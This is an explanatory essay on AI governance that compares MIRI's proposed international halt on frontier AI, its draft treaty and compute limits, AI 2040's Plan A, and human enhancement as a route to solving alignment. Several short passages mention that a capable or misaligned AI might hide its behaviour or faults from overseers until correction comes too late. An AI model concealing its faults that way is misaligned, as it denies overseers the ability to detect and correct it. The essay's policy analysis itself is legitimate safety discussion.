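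The law also restricts germline engineering. According to Mother Jones, Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and the US government can't fund research on embryo editing. China imprisoned the biophysicist He Jiankui for three years after he announced the birth of edited twins in 2018, although new Chinese rules in 2025 may allow some work under official supervision. Even with an international halt on AI, governments would have to permit germline engineering separately.

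Public opinion might make that difficult. Benson-Tilsen roughly estimates that 45% of people would accept genetic choices to prevent disease and 30% would accept them to raise intelligence. Some commenters on *New cause area* called the idea eugenics. One argued that its inventors would have no control over how governments used it, and that people in a country with enhanced children would come to look down on a neighbouring country without them. Benson-Tilsen rejects coercion and wants the technology to be cheap and open to everyone, so that no separate class forms. He agrees this would take deliberate effort and that society has not yet worked out how to do it.

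Philanthropic money for the larger aim is scarce. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives grants to projects concerned with humanity's long-term future, planned to spend $2–4 million on a round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", at most about an eighth of what Preventive raised for preventing disease. Benson-Tilsen, who founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024, was one of the people recommending grants. He said he was looking for ways to make world-class geniuses possible and was much less interested in small gains.

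## Why the halt has to come before enhancement

MIRI puts the halt first because it thinks enhancement would be too slow to outpace AI development. Children with engineered genomes would need about two decades to grow up and then further years or decades to solve alignment.

Benson-Tilsen hopes that more funding could make enhanced people available in about 40 years. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research.

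MIRI's argument would hold even if enhanced people already existed. Suppose a team of them started today and needed ten years to design an aligned superintelligence, while an AI company needed three years to build an unaligned one. The company would finish first. The team could speed up only by skipping checks, and better checking is MIRI's main reason for wanting enhanced researchers.

This argument assumes that the team can help only by finishing its design. In a 2026 *FAQ* on whether AI will come too soon for reprogenetics, Benson-Tilsen lists other things enhanced people might do, such as finding ways to enforce a stronger ban or improving how societies make decisions. Such work could be useful during a race, since persuading a government may take less time than designing a safe mind, but it couldn't begin until enhanced people existed.

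MIRI's order is about which effort has to succeed first. It doesn't require biologists to wait for a treaty.

### The terms of 2023

Under the halt Yudkowsky described in his TIME op-ed, governments would shut down the large computer clusters that train the most capable AI, with no exceptions for states or militaries. They would track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system. They would lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. If the United States went first, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage.

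Yudkowsky also wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement. He wrote that they should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

Readers who debated the op-ed online disagreed about how extreme this was. Some thought any serious ban must ultimately rest on force, and expected governments to try diplomacy and sanctions first. One pointed out that Israeli air raids on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007 did not lead to war. But Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons, so these raids are a poor guide to what would happen if someone bombed a data centre in China. Another reader, who put the chance of catastrophe from AI below 20%, thought the plan was more likely than AI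 to kill everyone.

Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of the danger. Someone who thinks extinction is more than 90% likely without a halt can accept a considerable risk of war to get one. For someone who thinks it is 20% likely, whether to accept that risk depends on how likely the threat of force is to cause a nuclear war and how likely it is to stop AI. Yudkowsky gave no figure for either.

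### The off switch

Bourgon's January 2024 strategy update included a fallback for governments that weren't ready to halt AI development. They could build an "off switch", the legal and technical capability to shut down a dangerous project or impose an indefinite moratorium later. Officials would need to know where the chips were and have the authority to order their owners to stop using them. Bourgon thought a major AI disaster short of extinction might alarm policymakers, who could then build on earlier groundwork.

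An off switch is easier to agree on than a halt because nobody has to give up any AI yet. But it only works if somebody decides to use it in time. A government that feared falling behind a rival would have a reason to wait, and a capable AI might hide behaviour that would have alarmed the government.

MIRI was less keen on this approach by the time the book came out. In a note to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI advises against small steps that only keep a shutdown possible, because it considers the situation already out of hand and isn't confident that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late. Its governance researchers still work on such steps in case governments prefer them.

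### The draft treaty

The draft treaty, for which MIRI thanks its Technical Governance Team, has fifteen articles and would create an International Superintelligence Agency to implement them. The treaty defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system met that definition, so the treaty would treat any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

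The limits are in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs during training. They apply to anyone, but the agency would only monitor clusters with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the treaty's figure of 990 trillion operations per second for each chip, the largest unmonitored cluster would reach the limits in these times:

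| Amount of training | Rule in the draft treaty | Time for 16 H100 chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report beforehand; the agency may monitor or pause the run | 7 days to 2 years |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned | More than 73 days |

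Real clusters rarely reach full speed, so the actual times would be longer. The ban would cover most of what AI companies do. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a later version, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale or do much to improve an old one.

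A fixed limit on computing would not be enough for a halt of several decades. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. After ten years, a cluster of 16 chips could do in about 17 hours what had once taken it two years. Inspectors would then have to search for very small computers, or the agency would have to cut the limit to about a thousandth of the original.

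The treaty therefore also restricts research into more capable or efficient training methods, training across scattered computers, better AI chips, and kinds of AI other than machine learning. The agency would decide which research to ban and which to monitor. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research, and inspectors could interview people who used to do it and track where they worked. MIRI notes that few people may have the necessary skills. In 2025 David Luan, who ran an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

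These rules would be hardest to enforce on what Benson-Tilsen calls Blue research, which needs new ideas but little equipment. In his *FAQ*, he writes that governments probably can't ban progress in it, though social and political pressure might slow it down. If he is right, even a well-enforced halt would become less secure every year, and the world would need some other protection before a small group discovered how to build superintelligence cheaply.

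The draft also narrows Yudkowsky's threat of force. Except in emergencies, governments would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then sabotage, seize or destroy equipment, but they would have to state their reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. They could not use the treaty as an excuse to take territory or replace a government. These limits make abuse less likely, but they don't solve the problem of a nuclear-armed state that refuses to comply and threatens to retaliate.

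### An agreement led by the United States and China

Two months after the book came out, MIRI's governance team published another version of the book's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has the same numerical limits but gives more power to the United States and China. Its council starts with only these two countries, which must agree, whereas the council in the book's draft has 15 members and makes most decisions by majority vote.

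Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to halt AI development, and then everyone else. They think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Neither delay would be long enough for an enhanced child to finish school.

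MIRI's researchers consider the agreement technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but admit that governments lack the political will. They also acknowledge that people would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and the system of control could help authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable.

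MIRI's *Summary* describes how governments might reach a halt in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, start tracking their own chips and research, and share some information. Next they would set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would then test ways of verifying limits before agreeing to any. The early stages would give governments much of what they need for an off switch, so they include some of the small steps that MIRI had been reluctant to recommend on their own.

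### When the halt would end

None of these documents contains a test that officials could use to decide when to resume. Bourgon's 2024 condition that knowledge must have "drastically changed" leaves officials to judge how much change is enough. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last as long as it takes to solve alignment's critical problems, "potentially decades". They also cite a public statement from late 2025 that would ban superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely.

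By MIRI's own reasoning, agreement among today's scientists on an alignment idea would be weak evidence that it works, and a long halt would give them more time to agree on a bad one. Enhancement therefore matters for ending the halt, because it might produce people who can judge these ideas better. It would also give regulators an intermediate goal, which Soares expected to be less risky than building safe AI and to have clearer criteria for success.

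The draft treaty has unlimited duration, with a conference every three years to review how it is working. Its purpose can change only if no member objects, so a single country could keep the ban on superintelligence in force for ever. The numerical limits are much easier to change. A majority of the 15-member council can approve new ones, and because a meeting needs only ten members, six votes could raise the limit on training. The halt could therefore become much weaker without officially ending. The version by Scher and colleagues lowers this risk by requiring the United States and China to agree.

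A country could also leave the treaty after giving 12 months' notice. But it would first have to give up or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and other countries could still use force if it tried to build a superintelligence.

### Whether to work on the halt or on enhancement

After MIRI announced its 2024 strategy, a reader asked whether someone worried about AI should campaign for a halt or help develop uploading. The reader thought work on uploading should start early, because a new field needs years to train people and a halt might not last long enough to build the field from scratch. Another reader answered that campaigning was the better choice, because uploading and serious cognitive enhancement were probably decades away and extremely dangerous AI only a few years away.

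Benson-Tilsen's case for enhancement begins with how few people work on it. He asks whether someone would rather be the 3,000th person in AI safety, the 300th in AI regulation or the 3rd trying to speed up enhancement. He calls a ban a top priority, but asks, "what is a pause for?" He thinks the time is wasted if nobody uses it to work on a lasting solution, and compares this to bailing water out of a leaking boat without mending the hull.

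He also has a calculation for people who expect AI soon. Suppose the chance that dangerous AI arrives is the same every year, as long as it hasn't arrived yet. If that yearly chance is *h*, the chance of getting through *n* years without it is (1 − *h*)^*n*. If enhancement would make the world safe after 50 years, and extra work on it makes the world safe after 40, the gain in the chance of survival is

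(1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50.

Benson-Tilsen works this out for yearly chances of 5% and 10%. The table adds a lower and a higher one.

| Yearly chance of dangerous AI | Chance of reaching year 50 without it | Chance of reaching year 40 without it | Gain from finishing ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36.4% | 44.6% | 8.2 percentage points |
| 5% | 7.7% | 12.9% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0 point |
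| 20% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |

If dangerous AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, it is more likely than not to arrive within seven years. Even at that rate, finishing enhancement ten years sooner raises the chance of survival by about one percentage point, which matters a great deal if everyone's life is at stake. At a yearly chance of 20%, the gain practically disappears. The calculation assumes that enhancement certainly works by the stated year and that dangerous AI is always fatal. If enhancement had only a 20% chance of making the world safe, the gain at a yearly risk of 10% would be about 0.2 percentage points.

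The same formula shows why MIRI puts the halt first. If the yearly risk is 10% and a complete halt removes it for the first 30 years, after which it returns, then finishing enhancement in year 50 gives about a 12% chance of survival, compared with 0.5% without the halt. Finishing in year 40 instead raises the chance to 35%, a gain of about 23 points, compared with about one point without the halt.

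So a halt is far more valuable than faster enhancement if AI is near, but a temporary halt also makes faster enhancement much more valuable. It therefore makes sense for governments and campaigners to put the halt first, and for a biologist who can't help negotiate a treaty to work on enhancement now.

### Whether enhancement matters if AI is near

Benson-Tilsen accepts that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if dangerous AI arrives within 15 years. But he doesn't think anyone should be more than about 80% confident that it will. In his view, current systems got most of their abilities by copying the products of human thought, so their rapid progress doesn't show that they can come up with good new concepts themselves. They also need far more examples than people do to learn something. He expects AI to speed up coding more than the research that matters most, because coding isn't what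 holds that research back.

Kokotajlo gives more weight to the trend. He told Rodriguez and Cox that people have repeatedly predicted that this kind of AI would hit a wall, and that within a couple of years it got past each barrier they named. He thinks the best remaining candidate is inefficient learning from data, but that this matters less in AI research, where developers can generate enormous amounts of data.

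A record of failed predictions is good reason to distrust the next one, but it doesn't show that no barrier exists. Benson-Tilsen's argument needs only a modest chance that AI takes several decades, because his calculation gives enhancement some value in those cases. MIRI's argument for a halt needs only a substantial chance that AI arrives sooner. Someone uncertain enough about when AI will arrive could accept both arguments.

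Benson-Tilsen would still switch to methods for enhancing adults if a Manhattan Project-scale effort tried to develop them, since adults could help sooner. Without such an effort, he expects those methods to take decades too, because each experiment could take months or years.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends a different use of the extra time. The nonprofit earlier published AI 2027, a widely read scenario about AI causing human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* has six authors, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on it in July. Under its recommended Plan A, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, instead of letting it arrive in 2030.

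As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, everything depends on joint regulation by the United States and China. Kokotajlo describes four principles:

1. **Buy time.** AI continues to improve every year, but governments prevent an intelligence explosion.
2. **Publish the research.** Companies reveal how they train their models, so that others can check their safety work and see what values they are putting into the AI.
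3. **Spread the technology.** Other companies and countries catch up, which prevents a few people from controlling the most capable systems.
4. **Keep it reversible.** If the agreement breaks down, governments destroy the data centres built since it began, so that a new race doesn't start with far more computing power than the old one.

AI advances under these rules until the mid-2030s, when governments pause it at a level above top human experts. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live well on a dividend from the AI economy. Researchers use the pause to make sure this AI is aligned, and then have it help align a stronger one. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* calls the plan an arms control deal that still advances research on alignment and control.

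Kokotajlo partly agrees with MIRI about how hard alignment is. He thinks a decade would probably be too short for humans to solve it alone, partly because a misaligned AI could hide its faults until it was too late to correct them. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could solve it in a few years. If they couldn't, the pause could continue indefinitely.

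The plans therefore differ over where it is safe to stop. MIRI's governance team wants to stop before AI can automate AI research, because that ability might lead quickly to superintelligence. Plan A would deliberately reach that level because it needs AIs to do research. MIRI's objections to trusting AI with alignment apply fully to the billion AI researchers. One of Plan A's authors allowed for this risk in an online discussion, writing that governments would have to pause at a lower level if their controls didn't work on expert-level AI.

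A breakdown would also have different consequences under the two plans. If Plan A's agreement collapsed in 2037, governments could destroy the new chips, but the published research and the knowledge of how to train expert-level AI would remain. If MIRI's halt collapsed after the same number of years, developers would restart from weaker systems and with less new research, since MIRI's treaty would forbid anyone to share discoveries that Plan A would require companies to publish. However, they would have less experience with AI that resembled a superintelligence.

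Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15% and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but he considers the alternatives worse. The people who wrote the plan give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

| Proposal | Where AI development stops | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| TIME op-ed, 2023 | A ceiling on computing power that falls over the years | No date or test |
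| Draft treaty, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP, with limits on research | No end date; members review the treaty every three years |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP, before AI can automate AI research | When it is safe, potentially after decades |
| Plan A, 2026 | AI that beats top human experts | Superintelligence in 2040, or later if alignment remains unsolved |

### Whether enhancement is needed at all

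*AI 2040* also sketches a longer halt, called Plan S, which its authors consider a serious proposal and possibly better than Plan A. When a reader asked why Plan S left out human enhancement, one author answered that enhancement was only one way to prepare the world for superintelligence, along with improving public understanding of AI, developing reliable lie detectors, and shifting the burden of proof towards companies. The author added that enhancement could make things worse if the enhanced people joined the race, or if brain implants made their users more capable but slightly insane. The author had also hesitated to raise the subject because it would upset many readers.

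The reader thought the alternatives were obviously much weaker, and that enhancement was exactly what people should do with the extra time. The reader argued that nobody could have this discussion if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations lower, and that people with IQs three standard deviations higher would probably see options that nobody sees now. The author replied that raising the whole world's IQ that much would take at least 40 years.

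The author's estimate is a good objection to the reader's example. It is a weaker objection to MIRI, which wants a team of exceptional researchers, because such a team could exist long before the rest of the population changed. The worry that enhanced people might join the race still applies to a small team.

The length of the halt may matter more to this dispute than any estimate of IQ, since ordinary researchers might solve alignment without enhancement if they had a century. One participant in the same discussion suggested destroying the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them. If the agreement failed, countries would need an estimated 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, during which they could negotiate a new halt. One of the plan's authors worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a greater advantage in a world with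 few other chips. The participant replied that spies would probably discover the project and that most of its chips would fail after about five years.

Enhancement would be less necessary if such a halt could last, though MIRI's worry about false confidence would remain. MIRI's *Summary* leaves out enhancement and suggests using the time for global coordination, more resilient infrastructure and research on the safe design of superhuman minds.

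People who think the danger is smaller have less need for a halt or enhancement. A participant in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggested a 1–40% risk of an AI takeover and preferred to combine many technical and political measures that each help a little. Enhancement could be one of these measures, but the plan would not depend on it.

### Working with opponents of enhancement

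MIRI tells people who dislike its views on enhancement that "we can still shake hands with you on shutting down frontier AI development". It suggests waiting until the immediate danger has passed to argue whether enhancement should be illegal or subsidised.

Neither the case for a halt nor the draft treaty depends on enhancement. The treaty's fifteen articles deal with AI, so each country could make its own laws on gene editing.

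The two sides would still disagree about what should follow a halt. One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy wanted people to accept their biological limits and thought superintelligence should wait at least a century, and more likely forever. That reader could support a halt alongside MIRI but would probably oppose ending it. Under the draft treaty, one government with the same opinion could stop the members from lifting the ban.

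Delaying the argument about enhancement could also prolong the halt. If governments banned germline engineering for the first ten years of a halt, enhanced researchers would probably arrive ten years later, and the halt would have to last ten years longer. MIRI can accept this because its priority is to prevent extinction. Benson-Tilsen has more reason to press for enhancement at once, because he doubts that a halt can hold back every kind of AI research.

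### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies also asked for ways to slow down, in an open letter about being able to pace the development of the most capable AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and the company supported it in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic wrote that its research on self-improving AI pointed to the need for tools to control the pace deliberately, so that society could prepare.

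Amodei had previously said he did not favour stopping or pausing AI, which he considered impossible because rival countries would continue and trillions of dollars were at stake. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed a slowdown. The news agency ANI reported that the proposal had three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

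These measures might help governments build the off switch that Bourgon described, because evaluators inside the companies could give early warning of a dangerous system. They are much weaker than MIRI's halt, since companies would keep developing more capable AI. In a comment quoted in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Soares had already accused Amodei of "softpedaling" in an earlier essay by giving five large subsections to subjects such as AI's benefits and the lead of democracies, but only one line to loss of control.

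A slowdown of a few years could be enough if developers were close to a reliable alignment method, but it would do very little for enhancement. If the slowdown moved superintelligence from 2029 to 2032, for example, a child born in the month of Amodei's essay would be about six when it arrived.
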